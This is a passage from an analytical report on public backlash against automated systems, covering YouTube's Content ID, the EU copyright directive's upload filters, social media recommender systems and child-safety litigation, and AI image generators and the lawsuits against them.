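Wang noted that his method could also monitor broadcasts for copyright, since it could search audio more than 1,000 times faster than real time. YouTube launched a matching system, Content ID, in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion over pirated clips. Rightsholders supply reference recordings, and the system compares every upload with them. When it finds a match, it blocks the video, tracks its audience or gives the rightsholder its advertising income, depending on what the rightsholder has chosen in advance. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, rightsholders chose the advertising income in the overwhelming majority of cases, and have received more than $12 billion since the launch.

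A match shows only that two recordings are alike, not who owns them or whether the uploader may use them. *Takedowns Over Classical Composers Highlight Problems Of Automated Content Filtering* (Cox, 2018) describes how an automated system flagged publicly owned NASA video because news channels had uploaded reports containing it. The American digital rights group EFF accused the system of blocking lawful expression and enabling "unfair shakedowns" of video makers.

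*Out of Tune*, by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, measured such errors by privately uploading several thousand videos to YouTube. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have caught. The researchers blame the false flags on copyright trolls, who claim music they do not own. Major labels got better protection than independent ones, which the researchers attribute mostly to YouTube's rules on who may use the system. The researchers chose the test videos themselves, so the error rates for ordinary uploads may be quite different.

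Yet uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of claims in the second half of 2023, according to Google's *Transparency Report*, although over 65% of those disputes succeeded. Either most claims are correct or most people with a good case don't dispute them, and the experiment makes the second explanation more plausible. The low dispute rate also helps explain why opposition to Content ID never went beyond complaints and public criticism. When a label takes the advertising income, the video stays online and viewers see no change. The uploader loses some money, often not much, while the label collects from millions of videos. Wilson's scheme predicts little resistance when costs are this scattered and benefits this concentrated.

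Video makers could organise when they had a stronger reason than Content ID. The YouTubers Union, a German-led group, could not strike in the usual way, so it mobilised members online, put public pressure on YouTube and allied with a traditional trade union, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Trade Unions in Transformation 4.0* (2021). Its main grievance was how YouTube distributed advertising, and Content ID was at most a side issue.

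### The fight over Article 13

In 2016 the European Commission proposed a copyright directive that would make large platforms liable for what their users uploaded, under Article 13 (Article 17 in the final text). Under existing law, a platform only had to remove infringing material when a rightsholder asked. Critics argued that filtering all uploads in advance would be the only practical way to avoid lawsuits.

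In June 2018 a group of internet pioneers warned that the EU's proposed copyright law would build "monitoring and censorship" into the internet. The European Parliament blocked the proposal on 5 July. By late August a petition against it had almost a million signatures, according to the campaign's own announcement, Save The Internet's *#1of1Million #NotABot* (2018). Parliament returned to the proposal in September, and negotiators reached a compromise in February 2019. The petition passed five million signatures on 21 March 2019 and soon became the largest in Change.org's history, according to the Washington Examiner's *Record numbers sign petition against 'meme' article* (2019). Nobody outside the site could check how many signatures came from real people, as DW's *EU to vote on controversial copyright reform* (2019) pointed out, so the figure calls for some caution.

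The marches are harder to dismiss. On 23 March, three days before the final vote, more than 170,000 people demonstrated across Europe, according to Reuter's *Protests against Copyright Directive* (2019) on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Munich police reported 40,000 protesters. In Berlin, the organisers claimed 30,000 and the police counted 10,000, according to DW's *Europe-wide protests over EU copyright reform* (2019). Some marchers in Potsdam carried banners reading "We are not bots" in response to suspicions that the campaign was fake.

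YouTube had an interest in the outcome and helped to stir up the protest. *SAVE YOUR INTERNET!*, by Riise, Åm and Spilker, studies YouTube's part in mobilising people against the law. But the company's position was more complicated than the marchers'. Julia Reda, a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament who led much of the opposition, said in remarks quoted by Commsrisk that YouTube would happily accept a law forcing its rivals to build what it already had.

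A thousand artists signed a manifesto in favour of the law, and Germany's journalists' union called the row over censorship a "phantom debate". Unlike artists who now campaign for protection from image generators, these artists expected automatic filters to protect them from people who copied their work.

On 26 March the European Parliament adopted the directive by 348 votes to 274, with 36 abstentions. Research Professional News reported that a motion to allow a vote on removing the most contentious parts had failed minutes earlier, by 317 to 312. It would have passed if three of its opponents had voted for it.

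### What the law required

Under the final text, a platform that hosts copyrighted material without permission escapes liability only if it makes its best efforts to get a licence and to keep out works that rightsholders have identified, acts quickly on complaints, and tries to stop the same material from returning. Start-ups have lighter duties, and non-commercial encyclopedias such as Wikipedia are exempt. Users keep the right to upload quotations, parodies and memes. Axel Voss, the German conservative who steered the directive through Parliament, thought those protections unnecessary but said that "we listened to the concerns raised". His remark is fairly direct evidence that opponents won concessions before the final vote.

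In *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union refused Poland's request to annul Article 17. It agreed with critics that large platforms in practice have to filter uploads and that filtering limits freedom of expression. It upheld the law because of its safeguards, including a right to complain and a ban on general monitoring. The Court added that filters that cannot adequately tell lawful from unlawful material would breach users' rights. It also held that platforms cannot be required to block material if they would need to make their own legal assessment to establish that it is illegal.

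The effect on users is harder to establish. In *Mandate to overblock*, Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023) checked in 2022 which of 83,676 YouTube videos from German and French channels had disappeared since 2019. Germany applied Article 17 a few months before France and wrote stronger protections for users into its law. Takedowns in the categories most prone to copyright disputes differed significantly between the two countries. The variety of available genres shrank in both, but more in Germany. Most of the period came before either law took effect, so other changes at YouTube could account for much of these results.

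Seven years after the marches, the European Pirates complain in *Consultation Feedback on CDSM* (2026) that one country may protect an upload that another suppresses. The Commission asked for views on the directive in May 2026, and 432 organisations responded, according to the Authors' Rights Initiative's *Report on the review of the 2019 EU rules on copyright* (2026). Technical consultations attract fewer people than petitions, but filters are now in force and the marches have stopped, much as Downs would have predicted.

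### Why people marched against one filter and not the other

YouTube's Content ID had been filtering uploads for more than a decade before people marched against an EU copyright directive that would make other platforms do the same. One difference was that people who disliked Content ID could in principle post their videos elsewhere, while the directive covered every large platform in the EU. The directive also seemed to take away people's existing freedom to post a clip or a joke without asking first.

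Video makers could also reach millions of subscribers directly, at almost no cost, and ask them for just a signature. Olson's obstacle to collective action is much lower when joining takes a minute. Politicians whose names anyone could look up were also due to vote on a known date, two months before a European election. This is close to the traceable link that Arnold thought leaders try to hide. Critics of Content ID had no such deadline and nobody to vote out.

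These four differences applied throughout the EU, but turnout at the marches varied widely by country, so the differences do not fully explain the protests. Reuter's list has about 200 people in Warsaw, 70 in Stockholm and 5 in Lisbon on the same day. Germany had well-known YouTubers on the campaigners' side, a Pirate politician who had followed the legislation for years, and a German opponent, Voss. Local organisation therefore seems to have mattered a great deal. Poland's government went to court even though few Poles had marched.

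News coverage was also heavy in Germany, but much of it was about the protests themselves, so it can't count as an independent cause. Identity threat explains little of the backlash, since protesters complained that filters were bad at recognising parody, not that machines had mastered the skill. The role of moral objections is harder to judge, because a filter that made no mistakes would have satisfied many critics, but probably not those who regarded any automatic check before publication as censorship.

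### Backlash levels and the five predictors

| Use | Backlash level | Salience | Identity threat | Visibility | Organised losers | Moral objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shazam, 2002–2026 | 0 | Low | Low | High for the use, but there is no loser to see | None | None |
| Content ID, 2007–2026 | 2 | Low to moderate | Low | Low for viewers, high for uploaders | Low: many scattered uploaders with small losses | Moderate, over wrongful claims |
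| Filters under Article 13/17, 2018–2026 | 3 in 2018–2019, then 4 in a narrow sense, because the law limits what filters may block | High in Germany in 2019, low by 2026 | Low | High, though people were reacting to a predicted loss | High in Germany, low in most of the EU | Moderate to high, over censorship |

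## Recommender systems

YouTube's recommender system determines who sees the videos that Content ID allows to stay on the site. Shops and film services ran such systems for years with few complaints, and social networks kept theirs despite several user protests. Between 2022 and 2026, legislators, juries and judges placed heavy limits on social media feeds, mostly to protect children.

### How a feed ranks posts

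Most feeds rank posts by how likely the user is to engage with them by clicking, watching, liking or replying. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that the software predicts this from how similar users engaged with similar posts. Past behaviour is by far the most useful evidence for these predictions. He estimates that TikTok would have records of over half a million videos for someone who had used it for an hour a day over four years.

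A platform can't score every post for every user, so a fast, rough method first cuts the pool to a few hundred candidates. A machine-learned model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate, such as liking it or replying. The platform multiplies each likelihood by a weight, adds up the results for each post, and shows the posts with the highest totals first.

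X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code. The January 2026 release left out the weights, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), but a later update included them. JOPR's blog post on the update, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, puts the number of predicted actions at about sixty. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report to the moderators −234. The example below uses these three weights and invented probabilities for one user and two posts.

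| | Photo from a museum the user follows | Political provocation from a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 4% |
| Chance of a report | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Weighted sum | 0.050 + 0.050 − 0.023 = 0.077 | 0.020 + 0.200 − 0.047 = 0.173 |
| After X's 0.75 multiplier for accounts the user doesn't follow | 0.077 | 0.130 |

The provocation ranks first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. If the chance of a report rose to 0.07%, the provocation's score would drop to about 0.04 and the photo would rank first. The photo would also rank first if the user and its poster followed each other, because X would then raise its reply weight to 20, as it does for original posts, and its score would rise to 0.227.

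Companies therefore choose the weights, and they can and do change them. Twitter's earlier formula gave a reply a weight of 13.5, according to Social Media Today. Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that Twitter was the first major platform to publish such a formula, in 2023. For most of the period covered here, users could only guess why they saw particular content.

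### Welcome suggestions and an unwelcome feed

Amazon introduced the first widely known online recommender in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Both used collaborative filtering, which suggests items that people with similar histories bought or rented. Both companies soon found that these suggestions drove a substantial share of purchases or rentals. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million film ratings from half a million users and offered $1 million for the most accurate algorithm. A lawsuit followed in 2009, but it concerned privacy, because researchers including Narayanan had shown that outsiders could identify some customers from their ratings. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest but kept recommending films.

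Facebook launched News Feed in September 2006. Until then, users had learned what their friends were doing by visiting each friend's page. News Feed collected those updates, including changes of relationship status, on everyone's home page. Within days, hundreds of thousands of Facebook's roughly 10 million users joined a protest group on the site. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, apologised, and the company added privacy controls but kept the feed.

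This was organised action, so it scores a 3. The protesters mostly disliked how much the feed revealed to their acquaintances, and the automated selection of stories was a minor issue. The episode is therefore weak evidence about hostility to AI. Joining took almost no effort, as with the later petition against Article 13, and News Feed itself showed people which of their friends had joined.

### Users who did not know about the filter

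The selection of which posts users saw became more important after 2006, but few people noticed, and nothing on the screen marked the missing posts. By 2010 Facebook was ordering stories with a hand-written formula that combined the closeness of two users, the type of post and its age. It later replaced the formula with machine learning.

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, studied what users understood of this. They recruited 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, roughly matching the American population in gender, age, race and socioeconomic status. All but one used the site at least daily. One question was whether a public post by an imaginary friend called Sarah would appear in the participant's feed.

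Of the 40 participants, 25 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. They thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. Those who had used the site for longer or had more friends were no more likely to know. The 15 who knew were more active. All of them posted and adjusted their feed settings, and they included all seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group, where statistics show how many people each post reaches.

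The researchers then showed participants their own feed beside a list of everything their friends had posted. Fifteen of the 25 who hadn't known about the filter were very surprised by how long the full list was. Eleven realized they had misjudged friends, for example by assuming that someone had stopped posting or had left Facebook. The paper's title comes from a participant who had taken a friend's silence as a sign that they weren't close. Nineteen participants, including some who already knew of the filter, were dissatisfied or angry about missing posts. Nine thought Facebook should not choose for them, while a few accepted the filter in exchange for a free service.

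Most of the anger faded during the session. When participants could rearrange the results, they moved 43% of their friends between the categories "rarely", "sometimes" and "mostly" shown, but only 17% of posts between "shown" and "hidden". Many of the hidden posts were birthday greetings and other exchanges that didn't involve the participants. More than half of the participants (21) came to appreciate the filter.

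Two to six months later, 30 participants answered a follow-up email. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less so. Twenty-one had started trying to influence what they saw, for instance by changing settings or being choosier about what they liked. Three used Facebook less, including one who had stopped altogether because she felt lied to.

This study is the most direct evidence available on what happens when people learn about a hidden AI system. It supports the visibility theory, since disclosure quickly turned indifference into anger. It also suggests that disclosure alone does not cause a backlash when the harm turns out to be small, since the strongest reaction anyone reported was leaving the site. Both findings need caution because the sample was small, there was no control group, and ten people did not answer the follow-up. Participants also spent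 up to three hours with a researcher and a tool that showed them exactly what they had missed, whereas most people learn about such systems from a headline. People who learn that way may stay angry longer because they can't check whether the hidden posts mattered.

People can also know that a filter exists without understanding it. *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, a later laboratory study of 40 Facebook users, describes ten "folk theories" of how the feed worked, some quite unexpected.

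### The emotional contagion experiment and the ranked timelines

In June 2014 Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic co-authors, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published an experiment on 689,003 users. For one week in January 2012 they had hidden some of the positive or negative posts in people's feeds to see whether the users' own moods changed. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand words.

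Press coverage was harsh. Critics objected that Facebook had tried to make people sad without asking them, and the journal's editors published a note of concern about consent. A privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, but nobody organised users, so the episode scores a 2. Facebook tightened its internal review of research and continued to rank feeds.

Facebook had been altering people's feeds every day for commercial reasons, so it is puzzling that an experiment caused more anger than the routine practice. Michelle Meyer and colleagues offered one explanation in 2019. In 16 studies with nearly 6,000 people, they found that participants often disapproved of an experiment comparing two policies even when they had no objection to either policy alone. Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn disagreed, reporting that people dislike a company's experiment about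 as much as its worst treatment. On their account, the public was angry about the attempt to lower people's mood, and would have been just as angry if Facebook had done this outside an experiment. Under either explanation, the grievance was moral, since no user had lost money or a job.

Two years later, users protested against ranking itself. Twitter had shown people posts and retweets from the accounts they followed in chronological order. When news leaked in February 2016 that it would start ranking them, the hashtag #RIPTwitter spread. Twitter introduced the ranked timeline within days, with a setting to turn it off. Instagram announced a similar change in March, arguing that users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. It went ahead although hundreds of thousands of people signed a petition against the change.

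Creators who earned a living from their followers had the most to lose. Narayanan writes that a large following matters less as a feed relies more on predictions, and that a change in the algorithm can "wipe out a creator at any time". Creators are easy to find and have an audience to appeal to, but they compete with one another, and many gain from a change that hurts others. They have had more success opposing particular changes than opposing algorithmic ranking itself. In 2022, Instagram filled feeds with posts from accounts users didn't follow, and an outcry from users, including celebrities, forced it to undo some of the changes.

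### The people who used to choose

Recommenders also took over paid work. In the 1990s Amazon employed editors to write reviews and pick books for its home page. Brad Stone's history of the company, *The Everything Store* (2013), describes how automated selection displaced them after it sold at least as well in tests. The editors disliked one program, Amabot, so much that someone placed an anonymous advertisement in a Seattle newspaper telling it that flesh and blood would win. In 2020 Microsoft ended the contracts of dozens of journalists who chose stories for its MSN site and replaced them with software.

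It is hard to say how many record shop staff and radio programmers lost their jobs because of recommender systems. Downloads and streaming closed most of the shops, regardless of how good the recommendations were. Radio companies had merged stations and bought scheduling software before streaming became popular. A dismissed programmer could blame the merger, the software or Spotify, and a court or journalist would struggle to tell which was responsible.

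These workers were also badly placed to organise. Shop staff worked in small teams for low pay, often stayed only a few years, and rarely belonged to a union. Amazon's editors, unlike translators, shared one employer, but there were few of them and they could look for other work in a growing industry. Customers got suggestions free and had no reason to defend a shop assistant they no longer met. Many of the workers took pride in their taste, but their complaints never went beyond level 1, so identity threat had little effect outside the trade. When a serious backlash against recommenders came, displaced workers played almost no part in it.

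### How children changed the politics

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave journalists and regulators thousands of internal documents. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. Other documents concerned a formula that Facebook introduced in 2018 to favour posts from friends and family. According to Narayanan, the company realised in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material.

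Parents already worried about how long their children spent on their phones. The documents gave them evidence that a named company had known about a problem, which is much closer to Arnold's traceable link than general unease about screens. Parents whose children had died testified to legislators and formed campaign groups. Unlike translators and shop assistants, parents also had allies in American state attorneys general. Most attorneys general are elected, and they have legal staff, powers to demand documents and a reason to take up a popular cause. Dozens of states sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in 2023. Because public officials ran the lawsuits and taxpayers funded them, parents benefited without having to organise a campaign themselves, which largely removes Olson's obstacle to collective action.

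The issue was also easier to explain when it involved children. Adults can leave a feed they dislike, but most people accept that the law may protect children from products that adults are free to use.

### Laws on feeds and age limits

The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. They must assess and reduce the risks their systems create, including risks to minors. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for violations. These duties have applied to the largest services since 2023 and cover Amazon's shop as well as Facebook, although book recommendations had not prompted street protests.

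New York and California passed laws in 2024 that forbid platforms to give minors feeds based on their past behaviour without a parent's consent. The industry group NetChoice sued to block California's law on free speech grounds, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand while the case continued. New York's attorney general published draft rules for the state's law that month. The R Street Institute also opposes such laws, and its *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* warns that too much regulation of this kind invites government control over the flow of information. The First Amendment is a stronger obstacle to American laws on feeds than to most other limits on AI, because courts may treat a platform's ranking as editorial choice.

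Australia went further in November 2024, when its parliament set a minimum age of 16 for accounts on major social media platforms. The law took effect in December 2025. Campaigns led by News Corp's newspapers and a radio presenter had kept the subject in the news. News Corp was also in dispute with Meta over payment for news, so its campaign suited its business interests, as YouTube's had in the fight over Article 13.

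A year later the ban has had limited effect on what teenagers do. Meta removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts (The Straits Times, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, 2026), but regulators say that many teenagers still use social media. In *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, Stanciuc (2026) reported a study in which 85% of Australians aged 12 to 15 were still using social media six months after the ban began. Both figures can be true because a teenager can hold several accounts and open new ones after losing them. The government defended the law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age (iTnews, *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*, 2026). The comparison suggests that ministers see the age limit partly as a statement of what children should not do, and that evidence of poor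 compliance would not overturn it.

The ban also only partly limits recommenders. It covers accounts, so a 15-year-old without one can still watch videos that YouTube suggests. Its supporters object to social media as a whole, including bullying and messages from strangers, so algorithms do not account for all of their opposition.

### Verdicts and a settlement

American juries began to rule against social media platforms in March 2026. In New Mexico, the state argued that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. The jury found thousands of violations and set a penalty of $375 million, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). In early August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month. Meta disagrees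 with the verdict.

A day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The award was only $6 million, but thousands of similar claims were pending. A Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

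In August four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, alleging that the company knew its products could hook children and lied about the danger (Ruwitch, 2026, *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*). Meta settled in the second week. According to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures, and 47 states agreed to end their claims. ABC News reports 48 states and up to $18 billion, perhaps because it includes Tennessee, which had sued separately. New Mexico stayed out because it had already won, and Florida stayed out because its attorney general thought the deal too weak.

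These cases concern the design of whole products, including notifications and endless scrolling, and the courts have not ruled that ranking by engagement is unlawful. The cases still impose binding limits on how the largest feeds operate, so they rate a 4 on the backlash scale.

### How strong the evidence of harm is

Researchers disagree about how much social media harms children, and very little of their evidence isolates the effect of recommender systems. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski calculated in 2019 that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge reply that such averages hide larger effects on girls and heavy users. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found better causal evidence by studying Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges. Students' mental health worsened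 after Facebook reached their campus, but this happened between 2004 and 2006, mostly before the site had a news feed. If their result is right, at least part of the harm comes from comparing oneself with others online, and a ban on ranked feeds would not prevent that part. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of Twitter's ranking, notes that almost no earlier work had tested whether ranked feeds give users what they say they want. The case for strict limits therefore rests more on precaution, and on what companies knew and concealed, than on a settled estimate of harm from algorithms.

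### Backlash levels and the five predictors

Users led the earlier protests, but they had little to lose and soon adapted. The later limits came from parents and public officials acting for children, 16 years or more after News Feed appeared, so forecasts of backlash should allow for delays this long. Identity threat stayed low throughout, so a deployment can reach level 4 without much of it.

| Phase | Backlash level | Salience | Identity threat | Visibility | Organised losers | Moral objection |
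|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop and film recommendations, late 1990s onwards | 0 among customers, 1 among displaced staff | Low | Low, except among editors and other professional selectors | High for the suggestions, low for lost jobs | Low | Low |
| Facebook's News Feed, 2006 | 3 | High among users, low elsewhere | Low | High | Moderate: small losses, but joining took one click | Moderate, over privacy |
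| Hidden ranking on Facebook, to 2014 | 0 to 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low until disclosure |
| Emotional contagion experiment, 2014 | 2 | High, but briefly | Low | Low until publication, then high | Low | High, over consent |
| Ranked timelines on Twitter and Instagram, 2016 | 2 to 3 | Moderate | Low | High | Moderate, through creators | Low |
| Social media feeds for minors, 2021–2026 | 4 | High | Low | High after the leaked documents | High: parents, with state lawyers acting for them | High, over children and deception |

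## AI-generated images

Image generators faced organised protest within four months of reaching the general public and a class action within five, whereas social media feeds ran for about 16 years before they faced heavy restrictions. Illustrators' complaints got public attention that translators' never did, although few people in either group belong to a union.

### How a generator learns to make pictures

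Most of the generators that reached the public in 2022 are diffusion models, which learn by taking noise out of pictures. In training, a program starts with a captioned picture and mixes in random noise:

noisy picture = a × original + b × noise, where a² + b² = 1

When the picture's weight, a, is 0.8 and the noise's weight, b, is 0.6, a person can still make out the subject. When a is close to 0, only noise remains. The model receives the noisy picture and its caption and estimates the noise. The program compares the estimate with the noise it added, adjusts the model to reduce the error, and repeats this over a huge number of pictures. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and a written request, removes a little of the noise the model estimates, and repeats this for a few dozen steps.

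Captions in the training data often name the artist, so a model learns to associate names with styles, and users can ask for a picture in a particular artist's style. Anyone with a copy of the model can make the imitation closer by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on a handful of that artist's pictures.

Lawyers disagree about whether an image-generating model contains copies of the pictures it was trained on. The first public version of Stable Diffusion was trained on roughly two billion pictures and fits in a file of about four gigabytes. That is about two bytes per picture, less than a single pixel normally needs, so the model cannot have stored most of them. But in 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that it had memorised a few. They generated 175 million pictures from the captions of the most often repeated training images and found about a hundred near-copies.

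### From novelty to lawsuit

In 2018 Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, a picture made with an earlier kind of AI, for $432,500. People argued about who its author was, but hardly anyone protested. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) describes public discussion up to 2020 as mostly about novelty and machine creativity. The discussion turned to jobs and legal conflict once anyone could make a picture by typing a sentence.

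Some of the earliest backlash came in Japan, where the start-up Radius5 launched Mimic in August 2022. Mimic let illustrators upload their work and generate new pictures in their own style. According to Nieman Lab's *AI-generated art sparks furious backlash from Japan's anime community* (2022), critics abused the five artists who had helped test it. Users also uploaded other people's drawings, which the terms of service forbade but the software did not prevent. Radius5 froze the service within hours of asking critics to stop abusing the artists.

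On 22 August Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and fine-tune. A week later Jason Allen won a $300 first prize for digital art at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he had made using Midjourney, a rival generator. He had named Midjourney on the entry. The judges later said they hadn't known it was an AI program but would have given him the prize anyway. The fair kept the result despite a great deal of anger online.

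The Korean illustrator Kim Jung Gi died on 3 October, aged 47. Days later a former game developer shared a model fine-tuned on Kim's drawings, describing it as a homage, and received death threats. Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, announced filters to keep AI pictures out of its searches and popularity rankings. In December, after AI pictures appeared among the featured work on the portfolio site ArtStation, artists filled its pages with copies of an image that read "No to AI-generated images". *AI vs. Human Paintings?* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a call for a worldwide boycott. ArtStation kept hosting AI pictures but added a tag that artists could use to tell AI companies not to use their work.

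In January 2023 the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt. According to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*, they complained that the companies had trained on billions of images without permission and offered works "in the style" of the artists. The photo agency Getty Images also sued Stability AI in London that month.

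Artists organised their protests and lawsuit without a strong union. They already posted their work on a few sites, so each could protest with one upload where visitors would see it. A class action let three of them sue on behalf of everyone in their position, with lawyers who usually take their fee from any winnings. Most commercial translators couldn't have done the same, because they usually sign their copyright over to the client. Artists could also find proof that their work had been used, because Stability AI had used a public list of web images. From September 2022, a website called Have I Been Trained? let them search that list for their own pictures, while translators had no equivalent.

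### Advertisements, games and borrowed styles

After the first lawsuits, most disputes were about particular images. In January 2024 Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, denied that an advertisement contained AI-made elements, then admitted within days that it did after players pointed out odd details in the picture. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards took back two prizes from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* because its makers had used some AI images during development. That month McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew an AI-made Christmas advertisement that viewers had mocked. Coca-Cola had just released its second AI-made Christmas advertisement.

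In early 2025, more than 6,000 people signed a letter asking Christie's to cancel an auction of AI art, partly because many of the works were made with models trained on unlicensed pictures. Christie's held the auction anyway, and it brought in more than $700,000.

Weeks later OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and users turned their family photographs into scenes in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Critics circulated a 2016 remark by its co-founder, Hayao Miyazaki, who had called an AI animation "an insult to life itself." OpenAI said it would refuse to imitate individual living artists but would allow the styles of studios. It reported that more than 130 million users made over 700 million pictures in about a week, so people who enjoyed the tool evidently far outnumbered the critics.

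Some of the angriest reactions were to images that took no commission from any artist. Keith Haring, who died of AIDS-related illness in 1990, left one of his last works unfinished to represent lives the disease had cut short. In late 2023 someone posted a version completed with AI, and *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharp backlash over disrespect for Haring and others who had died. As with the hypothetical museum portrait, the organised losers theory predicts level 0, but the reaction reached level 2, which fits moral objection better.

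### The court cases in late 2026

In the main American cases about image generators, courts have not yet reached the central question of whether training on copyrighted pictures counts as fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider, among other things, whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it damages the market for the original.

The three artists' case has moved slowly. According to the law firm Fenwick's analysis, *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*, Judge William Orrick's first ruling let the claim about training proceed but dismissed the argument that all of a generator's pictures are infringing simply because its training infringed copyright. More artists joined, and the case now includes copyright claims against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. Midjourney also faces a US trademark claim for circulating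 a list of thousands of artists whose styles its tool could imitate.

The artists have twice asked for more time in 2026. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026) reported that the main hearing had moved from November 2026 to February 2027. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) then reported that it had moved again, to 29 September 2027. At that hearing, Judge Orrick will consider whether the named artists can represent the whole class and whether he can decide the case without a trial. He has not set a trial date.

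In its British case, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected its remaining copyright claim, holding that a model that doesn't store copies of pictures is not itself an infringing copy. Getty has appealed to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. A jury trial in its parallel American case is due to start in January 2028, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025).

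Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued Midjourney in 2025, mainly over pictures of their characters. A court order requires Midjourney to copy the image and video data behind versions 4 to 8 of its models into storage that the studios' lawyers control (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026). Midjourney wants the studios to reveal how they use AI (Grant, *Midjourney strikes back*, 2026). It has also tried to narrow the case by citing a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling on internet providers' liability, which the studios say doesn't protect a company that promotes infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). The studios are wealthy and few, like Olson's small groups, but they are awkward allies for illustrators. Disney agreed in December 2025 to license characters to OpenAI, so it evidently objects to unpaid use rather than to the technology.

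Courts have reached different results on AI training in other fields. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that training on books was fair use, although one of them, Vince Chhabria, thought that a flood of competing works could defeat the defence in many cases. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld a ruling that the start-up Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal research tool on a rival's material (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training*, 2026). The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

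### Five separate complaints

Critics of AI images often make several complaints at once. These complaints would need different remedies, and most also arise outside the visual arts.

| Complaint | What might settle it | Where else it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Training without consent | Permission, payment or removal of the work | Translation, books, music, voices |
| Lost commissions | Replacement income or protected work, whatever the data | Translation and most other automation |
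| Imitation of a named artist | A bar on using the name or style | Cloned voices, songs in a star's manner |
| The output is not art | Nothing a company could pay for, though labels might help | Poetry, music, and photography in its early years |
| Flooding with low-quality work | Filters, labels and upload limits | Music streaming, online bookshops, social media |

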